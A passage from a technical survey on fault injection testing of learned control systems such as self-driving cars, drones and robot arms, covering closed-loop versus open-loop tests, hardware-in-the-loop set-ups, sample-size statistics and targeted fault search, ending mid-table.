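A learned component makes mistakes even without a hardware fault, so testers can also inject those mistakes directly. Nascimento and colleagues call this hallucination injection. They falsify the list of vehicles that a perception system passes to the program that drives the car, without modelling the sensor or the network that might have caused the error.

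Their simulated car has to cross a one-way street at a junction without traffic lights. Five cars with right of way approach at up to 54 km/h, and the driving program looks for a gap between them. A run ends when the car has crossed, collided or stopped for good. The team varied the type of mistake, its details, its probability (from 1% to 50%) and its persistence. The simulator checked whether to inject a mistake every cycle (about 14.5 milliseconds) for "intermittent" mistakes, but only once, at the start of the run, for "permanent" ones.

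The team carried out 9,661 runs with the injection module on and 8,695 reference runs with it off. Both groups had ordinary sensor noise, so the reference runs were imperfect too. The published statistics imply that about 1.3% of the reference runs ended in a collision, compared with about 3.9% of the runs with injection.

| Injected mistake | Odds of a collision, relative to the reference runs |
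|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.2 |
| Blind region | 4.9 |
| Positions rotated around the car | 2.5 |
| Vehicle that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Delayed information | 1.8 |
| Wrong distances | 1.5 (possibly chance) |

The odds are the number of runs with a collision divided by the number without. At such low rates, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of collision rates.

The details of a glitch mattered more than its type. A delay of 0.29 seconds had no clear effect, but one of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds of a collision. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by seven, while no rotation to the left had a clear effect. Hiding or inventing the first car in the row multiplied the odds by six. Doing the same with the third car cut them to about a quarter, or roughly three collisions in 1,000 runs instead of 13. This drop resembles the case where only the reference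 is wrong. However, the team could not count the four cases because it compared groups of runs rather than matched pairs.

The results for distance are doubtful. The closest approach to another vehicle averaged 8.62 metres in the reference runs and 1.73 metres less in the runs with "permanent" mistakes. But the average probability of injection in that group was about 18%, so roughly four in five of its runs contained no mistake. To account for the whole drop, the remaining runs would need an average distance more than 9 metres shorter (1.73 / 0.18), which is impossible when the reference average is 8.62. If the paper describes the procedure correctly, the two groups must have differed in some other way.

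The collision results are more convincing because the odds of a collision rose with the probability of a mistake, from 0.6 times the reference level at 1% to 8.5 times at 50%. That trend holds among the runs with the module switched on, regardless of how else they differed from the reference. Because many runs had no mistake, the ratios in the table probably understate the danger of each mistake. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many mistakes actually occurred.

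### Whether this is still fault injection

The failure of one component is a fault for the next. When a perception network misses a car, the driving program receives a faulty input, whether the cause was a bit flip, a glitch or poor training. Injecting a missed car is therefore fault injection, and it tests the driving program rather than the network. This study had no network to test, because the simulator supplied the vehicle list and engineers had written the driving rules by hand.

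This method can show which of a network's mistakes the rest of the system can tolerate. Random bit flips are poorly suited to this because most have no effect and the tester cannot choose which object the network misses. The results can also guide training. At this junction, reducing missed vehicles would help more than correcting small errors in distance.

However, unlike bit flips, injected mistakes have no natural rate, and the 1% to 50% rates in this study are only settings. To estimate a risk, testers would have to measure how often the real network makes each mistake in comparable traffic and multiply that by the share of those mistakes that end in a collision.

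They would also have to copy the pattern of the mistakes over time. If the simulator has a 50% chance of hiding a car in each cycle, only one disappearance in 512 lasts at least ten cycles, or 0.145 seconds. A real network that fails to recognise a car in poor light may miss it for several seconds. Nascimento and colleagues cite earlier work on learning such patterns from recorded data, and they leave tests with a real perception network to future work.

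The method also needs a place to inject faults. A single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands produces no list of vehicles for testers to falsify, so they can only disturb the images, the numbers inside the network or the commands.

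## Running the test in a closed loop

The harm from a wrong steering command depends on what the car does next. In an open-loop test, engineers feed recorded sensor data to the network and compare its outputs with a reference. The commands don't move anything, so they have no effect on the next recorded image. In a closed-loop test, a real or simulated machine carries out each command, and the network has to respond to the resulting situation. The same fault can be much less or much more harmful in a closed loop than it appeared in the open-loop test.

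### How feedback absorbs or amplifies an error

In the conventional controllers described earlier, feedback corrected a brief wrong command within a few cycles. A learned controller can do the same, but only in situations its training prepared it for.

Suppose a network has learned to keep a car in its lane from recordings of a driver who never strayed more than half a metre from the centre. Suppose also that its commands reduce the deviation by 20% per cycle within that range, but increase it by 5% per cycle further out, where it has no training examples.

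| Deviation caused by the fault | After 10 cycles | After 20 cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 0.04 m | Less than 0.01 m |
| 0.6 m | 0.98 m | 1.59 m |

The fault itself is over in both cases. An open-loop test would rate the second fault just slightly worse than the first, even though only the second takes the car out of its lane.

Errors can also grow without such a sharp boundary. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025), a theoretical paper, deals with controllers that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. It proves that for some control tasks, the copying controller's error grows exponentially with the length of the run, even though disturbances fade both in the machine itself and under the expert's control. This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often such growth occurs.

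An experiment on robot arms shows a similar effect after a fault has ended. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (June 2026) describes tests that locked a joint for a chosen number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy completed its task. The arm worked again after the release, but it was in a position far from those the policy normally encounters. An error can therefore persist through a machine's position, just as it does through controller state.

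### Grid worlds and drones

An early study of learned navigation, *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (Wan, Anwar and colleagues, 2021), found that feedback mostly compensated for brief faults. It began with a grid world, a board on which a program moves one cell up, down, left or right in each step. A run succeeded if the program reached the goal without entering a trap. The program had learned through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, and stored its policy in either a table or a small neural network.

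The team flipped bits at various rates. In some runs the corrupted data affected a single step, and in others it stayed in memory for the whole run. One-step faults had a negligible effect on the success rate, because the next moves could correct a wrong one, while lasting faults did much more harm. However, mistakes are easier to correct in a grid world, since nothing else moves while the program corrects them.

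The team repeated each test 1,000 times and stated a margin of error of one percentage point. That margin is accurate only for success rates near 0 or 100%. Near 50%, it is about three points.

The second part of the study used a simulated drone with a front camera and 25 possible actions. The drone had no destination and only had to avoid obstacles for as long as possible. Wan and colleagues ran each condition 100 times and measured the average distance the drone flew before a collision. Flips in the input image did little harm because they affected only one frame and neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Flips in activations shortened the flights more, and flips in weights shortened them most.

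The number format also affected robustness. Of three 16-bit formats, the most robust could represent numbers up to about 16 and the least robust numbers up to about 1,024. Without faults, flights were equally good in all three formats, so the wider range didn't improve flights and let bit flips cause larger errors.

### Several machines learning together

In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) extended these tests to machines that keep learning while they operate. Each machine learns in its own surroundings and regularly sends its policy to a server, which combines the policies and sends the result back. They tested 12 programs in mazes of ten by ten cells, along with four simulated drones.

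Late in training, the server's result is close to a plain average. With 12 machines, an error of 1.2 in one machine's weight therefore becomes an error of 0.1 in every machine's weight, while an error of 1.2 in the server's own result reaches all 12 machines in full. Consistent with this, faults in the server did more harm in the experiments than faults in a single machine.

Even with server faults, the group had a higher average success rate than a single program that had learned alone. The team attributes this to the lone program having experienced only one maze, so that it failed when a fault took it somewhere unfamiliar. The evidence for this is indirect because the team measured how sharply each policy distinguished good moves from bad ones, rather than how often it encountered unfamiliar situations.

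Further training also repaired the damage from a fault injected towards the end of training, bringing the success rate back above 96%. A test that stopped soon after the fault would have wrongly recorded the damage as lasting.

### Planners and controllers

How much feedback can help depends on how often the network receives new information. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A large language model, the planner, divides a task, such as making a stone pickaxe, into subtasks. A smaller network, the controller, then chooses an action at every step.

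Xie and colleagues flipped random bits in the results of the two networks' calculations to imitate a chip running at low voltage. The success rate collapsed at a bit error rate of about 2 × 10^−8 in the planner, but only at about 10^−4 in the controller, 5,000 times higher. They attribute the difference partly to feedback, since the controller can correct a bad action in the next step, while a single bad plan can misdirect hundreds of steps. They also found that the planner's normalisation layers spread errors more widely.

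The factor of 5,000 does not measure the benefit of feedback alone. A call to the planner involves about 50 times as much arithmetic as a call to the controller, so it probably contains more errors at the same bit error rate.

The effect of a fault also depended on when it occurred. Errors in the controller merely changed the agent's route while it was looking for trees, but they could prevent it from finishing when it was chopping one down, because chopping takes a series of precise strikes. A test that injects errors at only one of these stages would misrepresent their effect on the whole task.

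### What counts as a failure

In a closed loop, testers can define failure by what the machine does. For example, a test may count as failed if a dangerous event occurs, the control error exceeds a limit, or the machine doesn't finish its task.

| Failure criterion | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The car touches another vehicle | A near miss |
| Control error over a limit | The car is more than 0.5 m from the lane centre for over one second | A brief but larger deviation |
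| Task not completed | The block is not in the bowl after 300 steps | A dangerous movement during a successful task |

Output-level measures, such as a changed classification, can overstate or understate a fault's effect on the car's behaviour. A fault that changes a label from "van" to "lorry" may leave the braking unchanged, but a classification test would count it as an error. If a fault keeps the label the same but adds 5 metres to the estimated distance, the car may brake too late, yet the same test would count the fault as masked.

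Averages can also hide failures. Ten flights of 100 metres have the same average as five of 10 metres and five of 190 metres, but in the second set the drone crashes almost immediately half the time. Xie and colleagues report the average number of steps only for successful runs. A fault that makes the slowest runs fail can lower this average and appear to speed the agent up, so the average is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

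Testers should also record how close each run came to failing. A fault that reduces the closest distance to another car from 8 metres to 0.5 metres causes no collision, but it could cause one in a slightly different situation. Testers need to set the acceptable limits before they see the results, because afterwards they could easily choose limits that make the system look robust.

### Setting up a paired run

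Suppose a team wants to test a lane-keeping network with one flipped bit in a weight. It can set up the faulty run and its reference run as follows:

1. Describe the scenario, including the road, the weather, the starting speeds, and how other vehicles react to the car.
2. Fix the random seeds, the numbers from which software generates its random values. The simulator, the traffic and the network may each need one.
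3. Carry out the reference run and record the sensor data, the network's outputs and the car's movement. Repeat it to check that the result is the same.
4. Choose the bit and the moment of injection, for example a random cycle or the start of a lane change.
5. Restart the scenario with the same seeds and inject the fault. Leave the flipped weight in place until the run ends or the system itself reloads the weight.
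6. Observe the car for a fixed time after the injection, and apply the same stopping rule as in the reference run.
7. Apply the failure criterion to both runs and save all the records.

The two runs should be identical up to the injection. If they are not, something other than the fault differs, and the testers should find it before going on.

After the injection, the faulty and fault-free runs may diverge for reasons that have little to do with the network. If the faulty car brakes briefly, it may reach a junction one second later and meet different traffic. The fault caused that difference, but the new traffic may be easier or harder by chance, so the team needs many scenarios. The runs can also diverge if all vehicles draw their random values from one shared sequence, because one extra draw in the faulty run changes every later value for all of them. Giving each vehicle and sensor its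 own seeded sequence prevents this.

The observation window has to be long enough for an error to grow or fade. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (extended version)* (2026) uses 60-second closed-loop simulations of a driver-assistance system, divided into 6,000 steps. A fault injected after 10 seconds has 50 seconds to take effect, while one injected after 55 seconds has only five. If the team measures the window from the moment of injection, every fault has the same amount of time to take effect.

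The test also needs a time limit, because a machine that neither crashes nor finishes would otherwise never count as having failed. In the Minecraft tests, the planner revised a subtask if the controller had not completed it after 600 steps, and the whole task counted as a failure after 12,000 steps.

### Why open-loop scores are a poor substitute

Closed-loop tests take much longer than running a network on recordings, so engineers want to know whether open-loop scores can replace them. Research on self-driving cars suggests that open-loop scores are only a partial substitute, even when there are no faults.

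*DriveE2E* (2025) compares five driving models in open-loop and closed-loop tests. VAD had the smallest open-loop error, with planned positions an average of 0.89 metres from the recorded ones, but UniAD did best in the closed loop, with a success rate of 47%. The model with the largest open-loop error was also the worst in the closed loop. An open-loop test can therefore expose a very bad model but may not identify the best one.

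The August 2026 survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* gives four reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree. Recordings place the network in situations a good driver created, not in those its own mistakes would create. Open-loop scores often penalise a different but equally safe path. The recorded traffic does not react to the network's choices. Finally, closed-loop results depend on the simulator, on chance, and on the low-level controller that carries out the plan, none of which affect a recording. A closed-loop score may therefore partly reflect the simulator.

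Some newer open-loop scores check for safety as well as distance from the recorded path. According to the survey, these scores agree better with closed-loop results, but the two still rank some models differently. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that open-loop tests cannot measure recovery. This is a more basic limitation for fault injection, because the main question about a transient fault is usually whether the machine recovers.

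*Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap between open-loop and closed-loop results in robot-arm policies with corrupted weights. The team deliberately chose which bits to corrupt. One policy's success rate was 88% without the corruption, but with it the policy failed all 50 simulated tasks, even though each action had changed only modestly. The errors built up over about 200 steps. A second policy failed completely only after far more corruption. The team concludes that open-loop deviations do not predict closed-loop failure.

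Whether the change was modest depends on what it is compared with. It was about 62% of the normal size of the first policy's actions. The same small amount of corruption changed the second policy's actions by about 57%, but that policy was much harder to stop. Nearly equal deviations therefore went with very different robustness, which supports the conclusion.

The team selected the flips for their effect, so the study gives no rate for random faults. The team used random flips only as a control. With 300 of them present at once, the first policy succeeded about as often as before.

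### Simulation, hardware-in-the-loop and physical trials

A closed-loop test can use a real machine or a simulated one, and the same is true of the control computer.

| Set-up | Control computer | Machine | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | Any computer | Simulated | Large campaigns and dangerous scenarios |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real | Simulated in real time | Timing, program crashes and processor faults |
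| Physical trial | Real | Real | Checking the other two |

Pure simulation is the easiest to repeat and spread over many computers. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real control computer receives simulated sensor data and sends back commands, as the Thor processor did with its simulated engine. Abboush and colleagues also connected a physical steering wheel and pedals to their test bench for a car's control unit. They changed messages on the CAN bus, the network that links a car's computers, which avoided modifying the control unit's software.

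*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) describes hardware-in-the-loop tests of learned driving software. A workstation runs the driving simulator CARLA and sends camera images ten times a second to an Nvidia computer small enough to fit in a robot or vehicle. That computer runs the driving software and returns commands 100 times a second. Testers can delay or drop camera frames, turn the cameras, or flip bits in the processor's registers with the tools LLFI and NVBitFI.

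One of the systems tested has separate programs for perception, planning and control. With camera frames missing, it completed its drives at the following rates:

| Scenario | 1% of frames dropped | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | 99.6% | 99.6% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| Sharp turn | 100% | 99.6% | 96.3% | 88.8% |
| Overtaking | 97.1% | 87.5% | 73.8% | 54.6% |

At ten frames a second, a 10% drop rate removes one frame per second on average. This hardly affected vehicle following, but overtaking failed almost half the time. A team that tested only vehicle following would have concluded that the system tolerates missing frames. The lowest drop rate in the comparison is 1%, so it does not show how often overtaking fails when no frames are missing.

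A second system, PilotNet, is a single network that turns camera images into steering commands. With 10% of frames missing, it completed 90.3% of its lane-following drives and 84.6% of its sharp turns.

In the first system, bit flips did the least harm in the perception program and the most in the control program, whose output goes directly to the steering, brakes and throttle. The perception and planning programs are neural networks, while the control program is a conventional feedback controller. Because the programs also do different jobs, this comparison doesn't show that networks tolerate faults better. Faults closer to the actuators may do more harm because fewer later steps can correct them.

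Engineers built these tests by hand on a platform presented in *ADDT* (2025), which Yuan and Kurdahi helped develop. *FaultGene* is a language model that writes such tests automatically. Its tests showed the same overall pattern, with success rates within eight percentage points of those in the table. But the team had trained the model to reproduce results from this platform, so the agreement is not evidence that the platform behaves like a real car.

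In the study, each run takes about two minutes to set up and ten to carry out, so 1,000 runs take 200 hours on one test bench. Yuan and Kurdahi estimate that writing tests automatically cuts the preparation for each type of fault from 12 hours to ten minutes. For 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault, the total would fall only from 440 to 203 hours, because the runs would still take 200 hours. They estimate that the hardware costs under $5,000, compared with over $50,000 for a test car before insurance, maintenance and safety staff.

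### Limits of simulation

Simulated sensors usually produce cleaner data than real ones. A simulated camera may lack glare, dirt on the lens, motion blur or the slight delay between capturing the top and bottom of an image. Since bit flips do the most harm on difficult inputs, a simulation with perfect images can underestimate the share of harmful faults.

Pure simulation can also hide faults that affect timing. Many simulators wait for the network's output before they compute the next time step. If a fault slows the network down, the simulation pauses, while a real car would keep moving. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can include this delay, but only if the simulator keeps up with real time. If it falls behind, the delay comes from the test bench and not from the fault.

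A policy tested in the simulator where it was trained may recover from a fault there but fail on a real machine, because it is familiar with the simulator's images and physics. The drones in the early studies were trained and tested in the same simulator, and Gao and colleagues' simulated robot policies had received extra training on the benchmark used to test them. Conversely, a network trained on real images may perform badly in a simulator even without a fault, and the test may then exaggerate the danger. *FRL-FI* acknowledges the difference between simulation and reality by assuming that engineers will train a policy further in its real surroundings, but its experiments all took place in simulation.

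Faults also push the machine into situations where the simulator may be least accurate. A model of a car's tyres may be accurate in ordinary curves but poor in a skid, because its developers had few measurements of skids. A fault test depends on these weaker parts of the model, because they determine whether the simulated car recovers.

### Checking a simulation with a few physical runs

Physical trials are too slow and risky for a whole campaign, but a few can reveal whether the simulation is seriously wrong. The team should first drive the real car along the simulated route without faults and compare its path, its braking distance and the time between an image and the resulting command with the simulated values.

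If these differ, two more comparisons help to find the cause. The team can send the real car's recorded commands to the simulated car. Any difference between the two cars' paths must then come from the simulated physics or starting conditions, because the network is not used. The team can also give the network real and simulated images of the same scene. If the network's outputs differ by more than a typical injected fault changes them, the simulated camera is not good enough for the test.

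The team can then repeat some of the injected faults on the real machine, at the same point in the task and with the same failure criterion. It should include faults that were harmless in simulation, faults that caused a failure, and several borderline cases. It should also write down the predicted outcomes beforehand. Testing only the faults that were harmless in simulation would be safer, but the team couldn't then discover whether the simulation predicts failures that don't happen on the real machine. Low speeds, soft obstacles and a safety driver reduce the risk. The team has to decide in advance how to count a run in which the driver takes over.

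Gao and colleagues' trials on a real robot arm show how much a few runs can reveal. The arm had to place a block in a bowl, and the team used software to write the corrupted weights into the policy.

| Condition | Successful trials | 95% confidence interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 14 of 20 | 46% to 88% |
| Random flips | 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| Deliberately chosen flips | 0 of 20 | 0% to 17% |

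Twenty trials were enough to show that the chosen flips disabled the robot, but not that random flips are harmless. The intervals for the first two conditions are so wide that a considerable loss of performance could have gone unnoticed.

In simulation, a related policy still completed 9 of 30 tasks with the same number of chosen flips. The difference from the real arm's result may not come from the simulator, because the real arm used a separately trained version of the policy and had a different task. Measuring a simulator's error would require the same network, task and faults in both settings. Gao and colleagues did show that corrupted weights can disable a real robot.

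Suppose a simulation predicts a 90% success rate under a certain fault, and the real machine succeeds in 14 of 20 matched trials. If the prediction were right, 14 or fewer successes would occur in only about one in 90 such series, so the team should look for an error in the simulation. If the prediction had been 80%, such a result would occur about once in five series and would be no reason for concern. When the team corrects the simulator after a mismatch, it needs new physical runs to check the correction, because the old ones have already influenced the model.

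## How many injections to run, and where to look for the dangerous ones

The number of runs a team needs depends on what it wants to find out. To estimate how often a random fault makes the machine fail, testers have to draw faults at random, and most runs will show no failure. If they want to find the most damaging faults, they should concentrate on the places and moments where they expect trouble. A campaign designed for one purpose gives misleading results for the other. For example, 80% of carefully selected faults may cause a collision when only one in a thousand random faults does.

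### Sample size for a failure rate

A network with 25 million 8-bit weights has 200 million bits in which a flip can occur. If a test run lasts 6,000 control cycles and the flip can happen in any of them, there are 1.2 trillion possible faults in a single scenario, so testers can only try a sample. Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009), in *Statistical Fault Injection*, objected that engineers published results from such samples without stating how much confidence they deserved. Their formula for the number of injections is now in wide use:

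n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of faults to inject |
| N | Number of possible faults |
| e | Margin of error, for example 0.01 for one percentage point |
| t | A constant for the confidence level: 1.96 for 95%, 2.58 for 99% |
| p | Share of all possible faults that cause a failure |

A 95% confidence level means that if the team repeated the campaign many times, about 95% of the results would lie within the margin of error of the true share.

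The team does not know p in advance, since this is what it wants to measure. The safe choice is 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of one point at 95% confidence and a very large N, the formula becomes

n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.01² = 9,604

Once the number of possible faults is large, increasing it hardly changes how many injections the team needs. The team needs 4,899 injections for 10,000 possible faults, 9,513 for a million, and 9,604 for a billion or more. A bigger network therefore doesn't need a bigger sample, although each run may take longer. On a test bench where a run takes ten minutes, 9,604 runs take 67 days.

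Testers can also turn the formula round and calculate the margin from the number of runs. For a large N, it is

e = t × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

By this formula, the one-point margin that Wan and colleagues stated for 1,000 repetitions holds only when the share of failures is below about 3% or above about 97%. At a share of 10%, the margin is 1.9 points.

A margin of one percentage point may also be useless when failures are rare. If the true share is 0.1%, an estimate of 1% is within the margin but ten times too high. The team should then set the margin relative to the share itself. Estimating a share of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value takes about 96,000 injections.

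### When no injection causes a failure

If 1,000 random faults cause no failure, the observed share is zero, and putting p = 0 into the formula gives a margin of zero as well. That would mean complete certainty, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to look for the largest p at which a series without failures would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 injections without a failure, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of faults cause a failure. To claim less than 0.1%, it needs 3,000 injections without a failure. If one injection causes a failure, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/n.

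The throttle of the engine controller with range checks never stuck in 2,372 injections, so the rule gives an upper limit of 0.13%. This is no lower than the 0.12% measured before the repair.

### Runs that share a scenario

The formulas above assume that injection outcomes are independent. This is usually false in closed-loop tests, because teams inject many faults into a small number of scenarios. Many different faults may cause a crash if a car is about to overtake on a narrow road, but hardly any will if it is alone on a straight road.

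Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of two injections in the same scenario. It is 0 if the scenario makes no difference and 1 if all injections in a scenario end the same way. With m injections in each scenario, n injections are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 10,000 injections spread over 20 scenarios, m is 500. If ρ is 0.1, the result is

10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.1) = 196

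The worst-case margin is then seven points instead of one. A correlation of 0.1 is not extreme. At an average failure share of 10%, it would arise if half the scenarios had a share of 0.5% and the other half 19.5%.

More injections into the same scenarios barely help. Even a million of them in these 20 scenarios would be worth fewer than 200 independent ones, because the team would still know nothing about a 21st scenario. Spreading the same 10,000 injections more widely helps a great deal:

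| Scenarios | Injections in each | Worth, in independent injections (ρ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 196 |
| 200 | 50 | 1,695 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Testers can calculate a realistic margin without knowing ρ by finding the failure share for each scenario and treating the 20 shares as their data. In the example with shares of 0.5% and 19.5%, this gives a margin of about 4.4 points around the average of 10%. Treating all 10,000 runs as independent would give 0.6 points.

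The rule of three needs the same correction when many injections share a few scenarios. If a team runs 10,000 injections in only 20 scenarios, a dangerous type of scenario could make up 14% of all traffic situations and still have a 5% chance of being absent from the sample. Ten thousand injections without a failure therefore don't limit the share of injections that cause failures to 0.03%, as they would if the injections were independent.

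None of this matters if the 20 scenarios are the only ones the machine will ever face, as might be true of a factory robot with 20 fixed tasks. For a car, they are a sample of the situations it will meet. Reusing the same fault has a similar effect. A team that picks 50 weights and tests each 200 times has 10,000 runs but has learned about only 50 weights.

### Fewer injections for the same margin

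A sample that is large enough for a whole network may be far too small for its individual layers. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) showed this with ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 17.2 million possible faults under the paper's fault model. For a margin of error of one percentage point at 99% confidence, the formula gives 16,625 injections. Spreading these evenly over all possible faults puts only 27 in the small first layer. The margin there could be as large as 25 points, even though small early layers are often among the most fragile.

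The team also injected all 17.2 million faults, which took about 37 days, so it could compare the samples with the true values. The margin for a single layer averaged 1.57 points when the team drew one sample for the entire network. Drawing a separate sample for each layer reduced the average to 0.19 points but increased the campaign to 307,650 injections. These were permanent faults in the weights, but Ruospo and colleagues note that the method also works for transient faults if N includes every moment at which a fault can occur. Gavarini, Ruospo and Sanchez (2023), in *A Fast Reliability Analysis of Image Segmentation Neural Networks*, likewise found that a random campaign and a badly defined statistical one both missed some weaknesses of an image segmentation network.

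Testers can reduce the cost by dividing the faults into groups. Suppose that flipping a certain bit changes a network's prediction in 60% of cases when the original value lies in a fragile range, and in 2% of cases otherwise. If 5% of the values lie in the fragile range, the overall failure share is

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.9%

Random sampling would place 5% of the injections in the fragile range. Placing 16% there achieves the same margin with about half as many injections, because outcomes in that range vary more. The team then has to weight each group's result by how common the group is, as in the calculation above. Dividing failures by injections would give about 11% instead of 4.9%.

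TreeFI, which Bires and colleagues published in September 2026, automates this procedure. For each layer and bit position, it divides the values into ranges in which a flip changes the number by a similar amount. This step requires only arithmetic on the stored numbers, with no fault injection. TreeFI then calculates a risk score r between 0 and 1 for each range and assigns injections in proportion to

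W × √(r × (1 − r))

where W is the share of values in the range. After the injections, it multiplies the measured failure share of each range by W and adds up the results.

TreeFI needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes for the activations of the small classifier ResNet8, while an earlier statistical method needed 740,354 injections and over seven hours for the same target margin. Across five networks, TreeFI reduced injections in activations by a factor of 45 on average and 72 at most. For weights, the average factor was 11, because their values vary less.

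The savings depend on how good the risk score is, and the score is a guess based on the size of the numerical change. If TreeFI wrongly gives a range a score close to 0 or 1, that range receives few injections and the error may go unnoticed. Bires and colleagues tried 88 settings of the score on ResNet8 and compared the estimates with an exhaustive test. With 60 of the settings, every estimate for a layer and bit position was within one point of the true value. Most of the settings that made the score jump sharply from 0 to 1 failed this check. The team tested only image classifiers with single bit flips in 32-bit numbers, and counted changed predictions. In a closed loop, results also vary with the scenario, which a score based on stored numbers cannot capture.

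### Searching for dangerous moments

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare dangerous faults. If one fault in 100,000 would cause a crash, 9,604 random injections have only a 9% chance of including one. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) tested two self-driving systems, one from Nvidia and one from Baidu. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks produced no dangerous situation. Both systems recalculated their commands many times a second and smoothed them, so they usually corrected a single error before it mattered.

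The team therefore built DriveFI, a tool that predicts when a fault would be dangerous. It uses a quantity called the safety potential:

safety potential = free distance ahead − stopping distance

The car is safe as long as its safety potential is positive, and the team applied the same rule to sideways movement within the lane. In one example, a car is travelling at 33.5 m/s (about 120 km/h) when another car moves into its lane, reducing the safety potential from 20 metres to 2. If a fault then raises the throttle setting from 0.2 to 0.6, the car can no longer stop in time. The same error would have left more room to recover when the safety potential was 20 metres.

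DriveFI makes its predictions with a Bayesian network, which is a statistical model rather than a neural network. It consists of variables, such as the throttle setting and the speed, and arrows that show which variables influence which others. For each variable, it contains a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows leading to it. The selection works as follows:

1. The team draws the arrows according to the structure of the driving software, and repeats the diagram for three successive time steps.
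2. It fits the probabilities to data from simulated drives, some without faults and some with random ones.
3. It runs each test scenario once without a fault and records all variables at every time step.
4. For each time step and each type of fault, DriveFI sets the affected variable to its faulty value. It ignores whatever would normally determine that variable and keeps the recorded values of everything the fault cannot influence.
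5. It calculates the most likely speed, direction and steering angle at the next time step, and from these the new stopping distance.
6. It selects the fault if the safety potential was positive before the fault and is zero or negative after it.
7. The team injects the selected faults into the full simulation, one per run, to check the predictions.

In step 4, DriveFI cuts the link between the road and the throttle so that it can predict the effect of opening the throttle when the road is not clear. Simply looking up what usually happens in the recorded data would make high throttle look safe, because in ordinary driving it tends to mean that the road ahead is clear.

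The team applied this selection to Baidu's system in three scenarios. Each had 2,400 time steps and 41 types of fault, or 98,400 candidates. Most of these faults set an output of one software module, such as the brake command, to an extreme value for one time step. DriveFI selected 561 faults, of which 460 (82%) were dangerous in simulation, meaning that the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. The dangerous faults were concentrated in 68 of the 7,200 time steps. Typical steps were those when the software first registered a pedestrian or the car began to brake. In the scenario where no other vehicle was in the car's lane, DriveFI found no dangerous faults.

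Jha and colleagues report that DriveFI was 3,690 times as fast as an exhaustive test. Simulating all 98,400 faults of one scenario at nine minutes each would take 615 days, whereas DriveFI selected its faults in under four hours. Simulating the 561 selected faults took another 54 hours, which the reported factor leaves out. Including that time lowers the factor to about 250, or to about 760 if the exhaustive test also has to cover all three scenarios, as the selection did. Counting the random injections used to fit the model would reduce either figure further. A realistic speed-up is in the hundreds at most, which is still a large saving.

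The contrast with the 5,000 random injections, which found no dangerous situations, is also weaker than it looks, because those injections evidently drew from a different set of faults. The 460 confirmed cases make up 0.16% of the 295,200 candidates in the three scenarios, so 5,000 random draws from that list should have produced about eight dangerous situations. The random injections included 2,400 into the instructions of a graphics processor running Nvidia's system, where many errors disappeared before they reached a module's output.

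DriveFI can miss faults whose effects take time to develop, because it looks only one time step (about 0.13 seconds) ahead. It also assumes simple linear relations between variables. The team simulated only the faults that DriveFI selected, so it could not tell how many dangerous faults DriveFI missed. The method finds dangerous values at the outputs of software modules but does not show which bit flips inside a neural network would produce them.

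### Searching for dangerous weights

Testers can use gradients to find fragile places inside a network. A gradient measures how strongly the network's output or error reacts to a small change in one number, and standard machine-learning software can calculate gradients for all weights at once. *ISimDL* (Colucci, Steininger and Shafique, 2023) uses gradients to choose both the numbers to corrupt and the bits to flip. Influential numbers and bits are more likely to be selected, but every fault has some chance.

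Precision here is the share of injected faults that reduced the network's accuracy by more than a set amount. ISimDL reached a precision of 59.4% within its first 100 faults, and its precision was up to 15 times that of uniform random selection. The choice of bit was especially important. In one set of tests with ResNet18, choosing influential activations but flipping a random bit in them gave a precision below 10%. The best rule also varied between networks. On VGG11, another image classifier, using gradients did worse than making each bit twice as likely to be chosen as the next lower bit.

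In 2024, Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues used a gradient-based search in closed-loop tests of two driving agents in the simulator CARLA (*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*). The first, Learning by Cheating, is a research system that drives by itself. Its network has 21 million weights and turns a camera image into five points for the car to follow. The second, OpenPilot, is a driver-assistance system for production cars. It has a network of 5.8 million weights and returns control to the driver when its checks detect a problem.

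The team gave each weight w the score

(g × w)²

where g is the gradient of the network's error with respect to that weight. The product g × w is roughly the change in the error if someone deleted the weight. The team then flipped two random bits in one weight and let the agent drive with the corrupted network for the whole run. It compared 1,000 randomly chosen weights with the 500 and the 50 highest-scoring ones. A hazard meant leaving the lane by more than a set distance or, for OpenPilot, also following another car too closely.

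| Agent and choice of weights | Runs with a hazard | Runs with an accident |
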